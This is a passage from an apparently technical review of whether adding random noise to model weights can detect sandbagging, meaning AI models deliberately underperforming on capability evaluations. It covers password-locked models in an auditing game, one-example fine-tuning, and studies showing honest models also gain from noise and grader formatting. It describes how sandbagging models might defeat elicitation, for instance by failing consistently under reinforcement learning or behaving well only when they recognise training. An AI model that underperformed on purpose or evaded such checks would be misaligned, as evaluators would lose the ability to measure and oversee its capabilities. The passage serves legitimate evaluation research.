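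The correlation is probably inflated, though, because the unperturbed score enters both quantities. A low score means both a large drop from the original and a small denominator in the ratio. If two models whose original scored 90 now score 80 and 50, and each gains five points by luck, their ratios are 1.06 and 1.10. The model with the larger drop has the larger ratio even though noise repaired nothing in either. With so few models, an extreme case such as Oak's tic-tac-toe result could also raise the correlation. A cleaner test would plot the gain in points, measured on held-out questions, against the drop.

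The drop from the original model's score is also an incomplete measure of under-elicitation because, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, the original may itself be under-elicited. Unlocked Cedar had lost almost nothing on BIG-Bench Hard, so if its gain under noise was real, the noise must have improved something the original model also did badly.

Taylor and Bloom suggest a deeper reason why noise couldn't separate the two groups: password locking "is not structurally different to benign under-elicitation". In both cases, the model does better under some condition that the evaluator hasn't found. For a locked model it is a password, and for an under-elicited one it might be a better system prompt. The label "sandbagging" then describes how the model came to be that way, and there may be nothing inside the model for noise to detect.

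If that is right, the test may underrate noise as a way to detect sandbagging. Cedar and Oak probably don't represent themselves as underperforming on purpose. A model that does would have more of the extra processing that noise is supposed to disrupt, and the ratio of about 2 for prompted sandbagging is consistent with this. Taylor and Bloom describe another model, Willow, which wasn't ready in time for the game and is more likely to represent itself as deliberately underperforming. Willow is now public, and running the same noise test on it would help settle the question.

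They also consider two ways to make the game fairer. The organisers could first fully elicit the honest models by training them on the tests, so that any later gain would point to sandbagging. Or they could require the sandbagging models to understand what they are doing. The first option would make detection easier than it is in practice, because a real evaluator will test models that are under-elicited to an unknown degree.

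Cedar and Oak are only two models, both made from the same Llama, so the averages may not hold for other model families. The researchers also knew which models were sandbagging when they analysed the noise results. This usually makes a detector look better than it is, because a convincing pattern is easier to find when you know where to look, so the weak result here is more believable.

### Gains from fine-tuning on one example

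The false positives aren't peculiar to noise. In the second phase of the game, the investigators chose, for each model and test, a question that a stronger Claude model reliably got right and the model under test reliably got wrong. They fine-tuned the model on Claude's solution to that one question, going over it up to 64 times, and kept whichever of the saved versions scored best on the whole test. The researchers later ran the combinations that the investigators hadn't had time for. The gains, in percentage points, were:

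| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | BigCodeBench | Intercode CTF | GPQA Diamond | Tic-tac-toe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | 17 | 9 | 28 | 17 | 41 |
| Oak (sandbags on CTF only) | 7 | 6 | 36 | 5 | – |
| Baobab (honest) | 0 | 2 | – | 10 | 70 |
| Maple (honest) | 0 | 0 | – | 5 | 54 |
| Yew (honest) | 6 | 0 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (honest reference) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
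| Llama 3.3 70B (original of Cedar and Oak) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The tic-tac-toe gains are the easiest to explain, because models could win by copying the example's moves. Baobab's jump from 28% to 98%, much bigger than Cedar's, therefore doesn't show that it could already play well.

Copying can't explain Baobab's ten-point gain on GPQA Diamond, because every question there is different. Baobab already scored 13 points higher on that benchmark than the model it came from, so comparing the two would not have suggested that more could be elicited. The reference model also gained ten points, on BIG-Bench Hard. The investigators knew that this model was honest, so such a large gain made them trust the method less.

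Comparing Yew with the reference model shows roughly how noisy these gains are. Yew is a copy of the reference with extra layers that pass their input through unchanged, so the two should behave alike. But the reference gained eight points on BigCodeBench and Yew gained none. The investigators had trained them at different learning rates, which may partly explain the difference. Keeping the best of several saved versions also raises scores slightly by chance, as keeping the best of several noised versions does.

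Even so, fine-tuning separated the groups much better than noise did. Outside tic-tac-toe, no honest model gained more than ten points. In the four remaining cases where the password raised the score by at least five points, the sandbagging models gained 17, 17, 28 and 36. A cutoff anywhere between 10 and 17 points would have sorted those cases perfectly, whereas noise ranks a random pair correctly about two times in three. But the investigators couldn't know where to put the cutoff. With only one honest reference model, they had no good way to rule out that Baobab, which gained ten points, was a mild sandbagger.

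The size of a gain was also a poor guide to how much a model was hiding. Oak improved by 36 points on the hacking challenges after one example, but by only 13 with its password. The example raised its score to 64%, above the original Llama's 56%. So part of Oak's gain came from undoing sandbagging, and part from repairing damage or bringing out ability that the original hadn't shown either.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

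Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators should first try to remove underperformance, whatever its cause. That may be easier than detecting sandbagging, because it doesn't require telling sandbaggers from honest models. Training on one example brought both sandbagging models at least up to their unlocked scores on the tests where they sandbagged. It also helped honest models that had been doing worse than they could.

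*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability, and a few correct demonstrations can be enough. As an alternative, the paper proposes intervening on selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text. This is meant to recover hidden ability while barely changing the accuracy of honest models, both of which a detector needs. But the method uses 400 exam questions for supervision and tuning, far more than the single example in the auditing game.

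Noise was less effective than fine-tuning at eliciting ability. On BIG-Bench Hard, the best noise draw raised locked Cedar's score about as much as one example did, but on GPQA Diamond fine-tuning achieved a ratio of 1.46, compared with 1.25 for noise. Taylor and colleagues think noise might have approached fine-tuning's results "with great effort", and with false positives.

There are several objections to relying on training. Training on demonstrations requires correct ones, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Demonstrations from another model can also disrupt the style of reasoning a model has developed for itself. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, needs no demonstrations, but a model could defeat it by failing so consistently that it never gives a good answer to reward. A model might also recognise when it is in training, do well there, and go on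 sandbagging elsewhere.

The training also has to cover the right task. Training on one example from BIG-Bench Hard raised Oak's score on that test by seven points but did not improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, raised no scores.

Evaluators still need to detect sandbagging even if they can remove it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the study for a general audience, points out that a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways. Fine-tuning might restore its exam scores without removing the other deception, and an evaluator who looked only at the final scores wouldn't know there was a problem. The summary adds that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model. Adding noise doesn't help them much, because it also requires access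 to the weights. It does work without a demonstration, as long as there is some way to mark the answers.

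## Random weight changes that improve ordinary pretrained models

Most of the honest models in the first two studies were controls for sandbagging experiments, and making a control can damage it, as happened with Oak. Gan and Isola studied ordinary models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, which nobody had locked or told to underperform. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and found many noised copies that beat the original at a particular task. They call the region around a large model's weights a thicket because these copies are so common there and are good at different tasks.

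If these findings are right, noise tests should flag many models that are hiding nothing. However, the largest gains come from having 50 noised copies vote on each answer, while a noise test scores one copy at a time. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the gain from a single copy, which is usually much smaller.

### How many random changes help

Gan and Isola define the *solution density* as the probability that a random change to the weights raises the score by at least a margin $m$:

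$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $s$ is the score on the task. With $m = 0$, the density counts every copy that scores at least as high as the original.

The experiment used 500 noised copies of each Qwen2.5 model, at $\sigma = 0.005$. On GSM8K, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share of copies that gained at least 5% also rose steadily with model size.

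A density of 64% is limited evidence of improvement, because noise that neither helps nor hurts on average would still leave roughly half the copies at or above the baseline, and 57% in the earlier example with 100 questions. Much of the rise from 0% to 64% may therefore mean only that larger models tolerate this amount of noise better, which fits the wider basins that Chen and colleagues found. The densities with a positive margin are better evidence of real improvement, because harmless noise rarely adds 5% on a long test.

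The 0% for the smallest model also depends on the noise level. At $\sigma = 0.005$, every draw lowered that model's GSM8K score, but Gan and Isola raised the same model's score on that test with noise levels between 0.001 and 0.003. A sweep from 0 to 0.01, like the one in the first sandbagging study, would include those lower levels. An evaluator therefore can't use the density at one noise level to predict how often a whole sweep will flag an honest model.

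### Specialists, or different kinds of luck

The copies might all be better for the same reason, for instance because the original weights were slightly off and most small moves correct them. Gan and Isola argue instead that the copies are specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others. They scored 500 copies on seven tasks: four kinds of maths, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They then ranked the copies on each task and calculated

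$$D = 1 - \bar{\rho}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks. If some copies were better all round, the rankings would agree and $D$ would be close to 0. If a copy's rank on one task revealed nothing about its rank on another, $D$ would be 1. With seven tasks, $D$ can go as high as 7/6, or about 1.17, if doing well on one task goes with doing badly on the rest.

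$D$ increased with model size. Individual copies also performed very unevenly across tasks, and some groups did well at maths and badly at chemistry. Gan and Isola conclude that the original model is a generalist surrounded by specialists.

But luck would also produce a $D$ near 1. If all the copies of a large model were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated. In a small model, a destructive noise draw would lower all seven scores together, which would make the rankings agree and keep $D$ low. The increase in $D$ with model size could therefore come from noise doing less damage to larger models. To check, one could split each task's questions in half and see whether the copies that do well on one half also do well on the other.

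Gan and Isola also reproduced the thicket in a tiny network that predicts how a curve continues, which suggests more clearly how noise could help an honest model. They trained the network on a mixture of shapes, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves, then gave it the beginning of a straight line. The original network didn't continue the line properly. A thousand noised copies continued it in many different ways, and some followed the line closely. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so noise couldn't improve its predictions. Noise didn't help an untrained network either.

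By analogy, noise can help a language model when the model has learned several ways of responding and the test rewards only one. For example, a model may have learned both to answer at once and to work through a problem first. On a maths test, a small change that favours working through the problem would raise the model's score without adding any mathematical knowledge.

### RandOpt step by step

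Gan and Isola turned the thicket into a method for improving models, which they call RandOpt. It has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ random seeds, usually 5,000, and use each to make a noised copy of the model at a noise level of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 training questions.
3. Keep the $K$ copies with the highest scores, usually 50.
4. Give each new question to all $K$ copies and return their most common answer.

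Unlike ordinary training, the method never calculates which direction would improve the model. Gan and Isola report the following percentage accuracies on test questions before and after RandOpt with 50 copies. MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems.

| Model | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1 → 8.4 | 39.9 → 54.1 | 19.8 → 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 6.7 → 52.7 | 58.8 → 76.4 | 43.2 → 59.7 |
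| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0 → 58.4 | 79.8 → 87.1 | 58.6 → 68.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B (base model) | 9.8 → 30.2 | 78.5 → 85.0 | 31.3 → 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 → 63.6 | 79.8 → 86.7 | 47.0 → 59.5 |

Some of these gains are improvements in reasoning, and others come from putting the answer in a format that the grader accepts.

When Gan and Isola discuss sandbagging, they cite a GSM8K score of 61.2% for the smallest Qwen model. In their full results, that score belongs to a method other than RandOpt, which improves the copies over many rounds before they vote. RandOpt reached 54.1%, so its improvement ratio is 1.36, not 1.53.

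Gan and Isola's best evidence that sandbagging doesn't explain the gains comes from the OLMo base model. Its developers have published its training data and code, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform. RandOpt still nearly doubled its MATH-500 score. Gan and Isola add that sandbagging is usually considered a property of larger models, while RandOpt also improves small ones. They also argue that if a model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, asking it many times and taking the most common answer should recover the right ones. RandOpt mostly did better than this kind of vote. Later results cast doubt on the comparison with voting, but not on the OLMo result.

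### One copy compared with a vote

A vote among models can score far higher than any of them alone. Suppose each noised copy has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over four other values. If the copies err independently, the right answer will win a vote of 50 copies about 98% of the time, because it gets around 20 votes and each wrong answer gets seven or eight.

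Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, give Gan and Isola's results for the single best copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Test | Original | Best copy ($K = 1$) | Vote of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| MATH-500 | 43.2 | 48.5 | 59.7 |

On GSM8K, the best single copy gained 9.1 points and the vote gained 17.6, so the best copy achieved about half of the vote's gain. On MATH-500, it achieved about a third. The improvement ratios on GSM8K were 1.30 for the vote and 1.15 for the best copy, and on MATH-500 they were 1.38 and 1.12. Both single-copy ratios are close to 1.143, the highest that Tice and colleagues found for an honest model.

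Unlike Tice and colleagues, who reported the same score they used to pick the best noised copy, Gan and Isola chose a copy on one set of questions and tested it on another. Their nine-point gain on GSM8K is therefore free of the selection effect, and it is good evidence that one random change can make an honest model noticeably better at a test.

Cendra and colleagues reran RandOpt with 1,000 copies and five sets of seeds, and got smaller gains. They also reported the scores on the questions used for selection, which are what a noise test would report. The gains over the original, in percentage points, were:

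| Test and model | Best copy, selection questions | Same copy, held-out questions | Vote of 20, held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 0.5B | 8.7 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 13.6 | 2.4 | 23.8 |
| Countdown, 3B | 13.7 | 3.4 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 7.3 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 5.3 | −1.2 | 12.6 |

On Countdown, voting raised the scores of the 1.5B and 3B models ten times as much as the best single copy did. On MATH-500, the best copy scored slightly below the original model on held-out questions, but a vote of 20 such copies gained more than 12 points. Most of RandOpt's gain in these cases comes from combining answers, which a noise test never does.

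The first column should still worry an evaluator. The 3B model's Countdown score on the selection questions rose from 12.5% to 26.2%, a ratio of 2.1. Taylor and colleagues typically got a ratio of about 2 from models they had prompted to sandbag. An evaluator who didn't retest the best copy on new questions would see much the same signal from this honest model, although its real gain was about three points. (The Countdown selection scores probably include some partial credit, so the exact ratio is uncertain.)

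Cendra and colleagues' own method is Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to decide which weight change to try next. In one search on GSM8K, they retested all 200 copies of the 1.5B model. Copies with higher selection scores also did better on the test questions, but only up to a selection score of about 80%. From there to 88%, the test score stayed at about 68%, so a more thorough search beyond that point raises the selection score only through luck.

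The same method also produced the largest single-copy gain in their experiments. One copy of the 3B model scored 34.5% on held-out Countdown questions, compared with 15.5% for the original. Only one of ten searches found a copy this good. Later searches didn't find one again, and RandOpt never did. So an honest model can have nearby weights that more than double its real score, but a test with a few hundred random draws would be very unlikely to find them.

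### The same gains without weight noise

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced large gains from RandOpt but doubted that the gains depended much on the weights. They first added noise to smaller and smaller parts of the model. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% without noise and 90.8% with a vote of 50 copies, each with noise added to all its weights. Adding noise to just one layer recovered much of that gain. Within the first layer, adding noise to any single component recovered at least 85% of the gain.

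They then left the weights alone altogether. For each copy, they drew one random number for every token in the vocabulary and added these numbers to the model's logits:

$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Copy $i$ uses the same bias $\epsilon_i$ at every step of every answer, with greedy decoding. For OLMo they used $\sigma = 2$, so a token whose random number is one standard deviation above average becomes about seven times more likely relative to a token whose number is average. The bias gives each copy fixed verbal habits. For instance, one copy might start new lines more often, and another might write longer answers. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RandOpt.

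On MATH-500, the logit bias raised OLMo's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while weight noise with the same number of copies reached 74.7%. Across four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the bias matched or beat weight noise on most reasoning tasks.

The seven-point advantage on MATH-500 probably overstates the difference. Weight noise reached 80.7% when there were 5,000 noised copies to choose from instead of 1,000. Dufour and colleagues also ran a closer comparison using Gan and Isola's code, prompts and answer checking, with 5,000 copies for each method. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The logit bias was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. The two methods therefore seem to do about equally well, even though the logit bias doesn't change the model's internal calculations.

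### What sampling and selection add

If the gains come from combining varied answers, ordinary random sampling should produce them too. Dufour and colleagues asked the unmodified model each question 50 times, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its answers varied, and took the most common answer. This method uses no noised copies and no selection. OLMo scored 77.7% on MATH-500, more than with 1,000 noised copies, and 92.1% on Countdown, slightly more than with 5,000.

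Gan and Isola reported that a vote over answers from the same unmodified model scored 66.8% on Countdown, barely above its single-answer score of 64.8%. When Dufour and colleagues used the released code, the vote reached 92.0%. Gan and Isola's argument that voting fails to recover what RandOpt recovers therefore doesn't hold for this model.

Selection helps more when the model is weak. In the closer comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 12.5% on Countdown without noise, 24.9% with a vote of ordinary samples, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with the logit bias. A weak model's samples are often wrong in the same way, so it helps to discard the worst copies before voting. This requires a disturbance that stays the same from question to question. Ordinary sampling draws fresh random numbers at every step, so there is nothing to keep from a lucky run. (Where the test is the chemistry task,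 selection mostly favours copies that name the most common reaction class.)

Dufour and colleagues also explain why noise in the weights and noise on the logits have such similar effects. For small noise, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the change in the weights:

$$\ell_{\theta + \sigma\epsilon}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + \sigma J(x)\,\epsilon$$

The matrix $J(x)$ describes how sensitive each logit is to each weight for the input $x$. In this approximation, weight noise only shifts the choice between tokens that were already plausible, and doesn't make the model reason in a new way.

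They found that when noise changed OLMo's preferred token, the approximation predicted the same new token 90% of the time at $\sigma = 0.001$, 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. The explanation therefore works well for the noise levels in their own experiments. It works much less well at 0.005, the level Gan and Isola used to measure solution density, and the sandbagging sweeps go up to 0.01. At those levels, weight noise may change a model in ways that a simple tilt of the logits can't reproduce.

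### How much better the selected copies are

In Dufour and colleagues' most useful result for sandbagging tests, the best single weight-noised copy of OLMo gained 11 points on the Countdown questions used to select it, but only 2.4 on held-out questions. If the original model's score on the selection questions was close to its usual 67%, the ratio of noised to original score would be about 1.16 in a noise test and about 1.04 in a retest on new questions.

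They also compared pairs of copies from the top 50 with pairs of random copies on 200 held-out questions. The selected copies averaged 69.7%, the random copies 69.4%, and the original 67.7%. Choosing the best copies from thousands added only 0.3 points. The random copies beat the original by 1.7 points, which could mean that almost any small change helps this model slightly at Countdown. But 1.7 points is between three and four questions out of 200, so the original may have missed a few of them by chance.

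If the selected copies shared a real improvement, averaging their weights should preserve it. The averaged model scored 68.4% on Countdown, less than two points above the original model and far below the score from voting. The noise directions of the selected copies were no more alike than those of random copies. Dufour and colleagues therefore found little sign of a coherent region of better models around OLMo's weights.

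They don't rule out such a region. Useful weight changes could lie nearby without causing a vote's gains, as with the Countdown copy that scored 34.5%. Their language experiments stop at seven billion parameters, and they acknowledge that weight noise may affect larger models in ways a logit bias can't capture. Most of their comparisons also involve votes, so the results are weaker evidence of how much a single copy can gain on other tests and models.

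### Which behaviours random noise can find

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found larger real gains for single copies, at least in some models. They studied 18 language models, most of them trained to follow instructions. They propose that the original model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning seems to add, and needs only a push to use them. They borrow Aristotle's terms, calling the unused ability a potentiality that the push makes actual.

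Their main evidence comes from an unusually simple form of training, which learns one vector per layer and adds it to the model's activations, using the same vectors for every question. Because the vectors don't depend on the question, any difference between the model's answers to two questions has to come from the original model. Training these vectors raised average accuracy across 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%. A standard LoRA adapter reached 74.5%, and on one of the models it had about 200 times as many trained parameters.

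This may explain why random noise sometimes helps. If one constant push is enough to bring out an ability, a random change to the weights may happen to push the model the same way. How often this happens should depend on how precise the push has to be.

Gröger and colleagues tested this by repeating Gan and Isola's search without the vote. For most models, they made 300 noised copies at each of six noise levels and scored them on 32 GSM8K questions. They then retested the best 20 copies on 64 other questions. They counted a copy as an "expert" if it still wrote fluently and gained at least 10 percentage points on the second set.

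They found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested copies were experts, but the average hides large differences:

| Model | Share of the 20 retested copies that were experts |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12% |
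| Each of the other 10 models | 3% or less |

With 64 questions, a copy needs seven more right answers to count. If noise turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, an average copy will reach this by luck about 4% of the time. This kind of luck may explain the small shares in the last row, but it can't explain 87%.

The experts also resembled models trained on the task in the normal way. The additional problems they solved overlapped with the trained model's about 1.4 times as much as chance would predict, and their activations had moved partly in the same direction. This is what one would expect if noise were a crude form of ordinary elicitation.

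The researchers then looked for noised copies that showed any of nine other behaviours, such as answering in bullet points, copying the input, answering in French or talking like a pirate. They had already trained a push that produced each behaviour, and they measured how far they could strengthen, weaken or rotate it before it lost half its effect. This gave them the size of the region that random noise would have to land in to produce the behaviour.

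Random noise hit the larger targets more often. The search found an expert in 17% of cases in the quarter with the largest targets, and in none in the quarter with the smallest. French, the pirate voice and a grumpy critic's persona had the smallest targets on average, and noise never produced an expert at any of them in any model. Many of these models can presumably write French when asked, so failing to find an expert doesn't mean the model lacks the ability. A noise test could miss a hidden ability for the same reason.

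The evidence for this explanation is still thin. The search found experts in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, all involving bullet points or one of two copying tasks. In the models that had any experts, the correlation between target size and the share of experts was moderate, at 0.43. Noise never produced an expert at returning the input's last word, a letter cipher or a lookup table, although these had larger targets than French and the two personas, and the trained push worked well on all three. (Noise was very unlikely to produce the cipher or the table, because each follows an arbitrary rule that the original model never learned.) French, the pirate voice and the grumpy critic were also the behaviours where the trained push had the weakest effect. It raised the grumpy critic score by only 0.19, so a random copy had to achieve more than half of that gain to count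 as an expert. For bullet points, where the trained push raised the score by 0.89, about a ninth was enough.

The explanation is compatible with Dufour and colleagues' results. A constant vector added to the last layer's activations changes the logits in roughly the same way for every question, much like a fixed logit bias. In both accounts, the change makes the model favour one way of responding over another without adding knowledge. The main disagreement is over how good a single copy can be, which seems to depend on the model and the test. Dufour and colleagues retested the selected copies of OLMo on Countdown and found almost no advantage, while Gröger and colleagues found large gains on GSM8K, concentrated in a few models, mostly from the Qwen family.

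### Honest gains and the premise of the noise test

At least on GSM8K, substantial gains in models that aren't sandbagging are not the "exceedingly rare edge cases" that Tice and colleagues assume. In eight of 18 ordinary models, at least about an eighth of the selected copies gained ten points or more on held-out questions. From a baseline of 60%, a ten-point gain multiplies the score by 1.17, which falls between the ratios for the honest and sandbagging models in the first study.

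The chance of finding an expert still depends on how many draws the evaluator makes. For Qwen2.5-3B, 87% of the 20 retested copies were experts, which is about 17 of the 300 draws at the best noise level. There may be more among the 280 that the researchers didn't retest. If about one draw in 18 is an expert, a test with five seeds has a 25% chance of including one at that noise level. For Qwen3.6-27B, the same calculation gives about 4%. This may partly explain why Tice and colleagues, who used five seeds, saw only small gains in their honest models.

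Read literally, the premise still holds, because it covers only models that are already performing at their best, and a little training would probably have improved these models. But this reading makes the premise much less useful. An evaluator would first have to show that the suspect model was already performing at its best, and there would be little reason to run a noise test on a model that passed that check.

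### Whether larger models produce more false positives

Solution density rises with size, so larger models will probably produce more false positives when the gains are tiny. More of a large model's noised copies score at or above the baseline, so an evaluator who treated any ratio above 1 as suspicious would flag large models more often.

Large gains don't follow the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues found that the share of experts was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B, 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 12% for Qwen3.6-27B. In Cendra and colleagues' rerun, the best copy's real gain on Countdown was 6.5 points for the smallest model and 3.4 for the largest. Gan and Isola found that, even with voting, the gain on Countdown was small for very small models, grew quickly from about 1.5 billion parameters, and then shrank as the original models became good at the puzzle.

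The likely reason is that a large gain requires a model that still works after the noise is added and that initially scores well below what it could reach. Larger models are more likely to keep working, but they have less room to improve on familiar tests like GSM8K. The amount of tuning may matter as much as size. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, had a share of 68%, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned version.

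A large model may again score well below its ability on a new and difficult exam, such as one that tests dangerous skills, and it would meet both conditions if it did. None of these four studies used such an exam or tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so the false-positive rate for the largest models is unknown. Those models' high scores on GSM8K don't establish that the rate is lower.

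## Correct answers that the grader did not count

A benchmark score depends on how many problems a model solves and how many of its correct answers the grader counts. Noise can raise the score by changing only how the model writes its answers. Such a gain requires neither sandbagging nor luck. It also persists on held-out questions, because the grader counts correct answers in the right format there too.

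### How a grader finds an answer

A model's output is usually free text, so the grader has to find the answer before comparing it with the key. The simplest graders search for a pattern. For maths problems, Gan and Isola prompt the model to put its final answer after four hash signs. A strict grader gives no credit for a correct solution without the hash signs. A looser grader might take the last number in the text, but if the solution ends "so she sold 18 eggs in 3 days", it will take the 3 instead of the 18. The comparison with the key can also fail, for example if the model writes "1,250" and the key has "1250".

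Some graders of multiple-choice questions read only the first token of the response. A model that begins "The correct option is B" gets no mark, even when B is right. If it begins "A quick calculation shows", the grader may record a choice of A.

Other graders ignore the written answer and compare the logits of the option letters. This always produces an answer, but it measures the model's preference before the model has worked through the question. On a question that needs several steps, a slight general bias towards one letter can decide the result.

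A second language model can also grade the answers. It handles unusual wording better, but it makes its own mistakes, such as rejecting an equivalent form of the right answer or favouring a confident explanation.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an output that contains no answer. Counting it as wrong lowers the score, and leaving it out may raise it. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, a pilot study of models told to underperform, Cacioli (2026) first treated refusals as missing data and then counted them as wrong. The main result was the same both times, but a noise test could easily be more sensitive to this choice, because noise can change how often a model gives a usable answer.

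### A higher score from a weaker model

Suppose a model solves 150 questions on a test of 200, but the grader can't parse 30 of the solutions. It counts the other 120, so the model scores 60%. A noised copy solves 142, and the grader fails to parse five of them. It counts 137, so the copy scores 68.5%. The improvement ratio is 1.14, about the same as the highest ratio for an honest model in the first noise study, although the share of problems solved fell from 75% to 71%.

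If $s$ is the share of questions the model solves and $p$ is the share of those solutions that the grader counts, the score is $s \times p$. The improvement ratio is then the product of two changes:

$$\frac{s'}{s} \times \frac{p'}{p} = \frac{0.71}{0.75} \times \frac{0.965}{0.80} \approx 0.95 \times 1.21 \approx 1.14$$

Better formatting alone can multiply the score by up to $1/p$, which is 1.25 in this example. If the grader missed half of a model's correct solutions, better formatting could double the score, matching the typical ratio Taylor and colleagues found in models prompted to sandbag.

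Noise can fix many formatting errors at once because they often have the same cause. The logit-bias method, which adds a fixed random number to each token's logit, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that at the end of a solution, the logit for stopping is higher than the logit for the answer marker by $\Delta$. Dufour and colleagues show that Gaussian noise reverses a choice between two tokens with probability

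$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, this probability is about 24%. If the gap is similar in all 30 unparsed solutions, roughly one copy in four will add the marker to all 30, and the rest will add it to none. If the noise were drawn afresh for every question, each copy would add it to about seven. The average gain is the same in both cases, but an evaluator who keeps the best copy gets credit for all 30 solutions in the first case. Some copies may drop the marker from solutions that used to have it, but the improvement ratio does not count them.

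Small weight noise should behave similarly, because it mostly shifts the logits. Chen and colleagues found that small weight changes often alter a model's wording but not its final answer, which also fits this explanation.

Gan and Isola give an example from image generation in which the score measures only style. They made copies of Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and added noise to the weights of each. They then used another model to score the copies' pictures against a word such as "blue", and selected the copies with the highest scores. A copy that tints everything blue scores well without being any better at drawing a corgi or a bowl of ramen.

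A formatting gain doesn't prove a model is honest, because it could sandbag by writing correct answers in a form the grader rejects. This would be a poor way to hide an ability, though, since anyone who read the rejected answers would see that they were right.

### Formatting and reasoning on GSM8K

Gan and Isola tested how much of their own gains came from formatting. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, made 3,000 noised copies, and had the best 50 vote on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. They then compared the vote with the original model's answers, using a strict grader for the original's format. The results were:

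| Original model's answer | Result of the vote | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, in the required format | Right | 55.4% |
| Right, in a format the grader rejected | Right | 19.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 12.3% |
| Right, in the required format | Wrong | 0.7% |

(The first figure follows from the other three and the vote's total score of 86.7%.) Neither the original model nor the vote received credit on the remaining questions.

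The original model's score under the strict grader was therefore about 56.1%, and the vote gained 30.6 points. Formatting accounts for 19 of those points, or about 62%. Gan and Isola count the 12.3% as better reasoning.

The improvement ratio depends heavily on the grader. Under the strict grader it is 1.55. If the original model also gets credit for the 19.0% of problems that it solved in the wrong format, its score rises to 75.1% and the ratio falls to 1.15. In Gan and Isola's main results, the same model scores 79.8% without noise, presumably because a more lenient grader marked its answers. With that baseline, the ratio is 1.09. In the first noise study, a ratio of 1.55 would fall among the sandbagging models and 1.09 among the honest ones.

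The split probably undercounts the problems that the original model solved and the vote got wrong. If the lenient baseline of 79.8% applies to the same answers, the original model solved 23.7% of all questions but answered in the wrong format. The vote earned marks on questions making up 19.0% of the total, so it would have got the other 4.7% wrong. Gan and Isola's 0.7% doesn't include these, because it covers only answers that the strict grader had accepted. Subtracting both losses from the 12.3% leaves a net reasoning gain of about seven points.

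This gain comes from a vote, so it doesn't show that any single noised copy reasons better. When Dufour and colleagues reran the comparison with the released code, a vote of 50 noised copies of this model scored 87.9% on GSM8K, while a vote of 50 ordinary samples from the unmodified model scored 88.5%. Voting alone can therefore explain the reasoning gain. Because a single copy can't benefit from a vote, formatting might account for more than 62% of its improvement, but Gan and Isola report the split only for the vote.

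They applied the same split to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. As with the noised copies, a large part of GRPO's gain came from formatting, and another part came from solving more problems. This makes sense because a strict grader rewards the marker on every question, and learning to write it is much easier than learning to solve harder problems. The split doesn't cover the other two trained baselines, PPO (another reinforcement-learning method) and evolution strategies (which improve the weights through many rounds of random changes).

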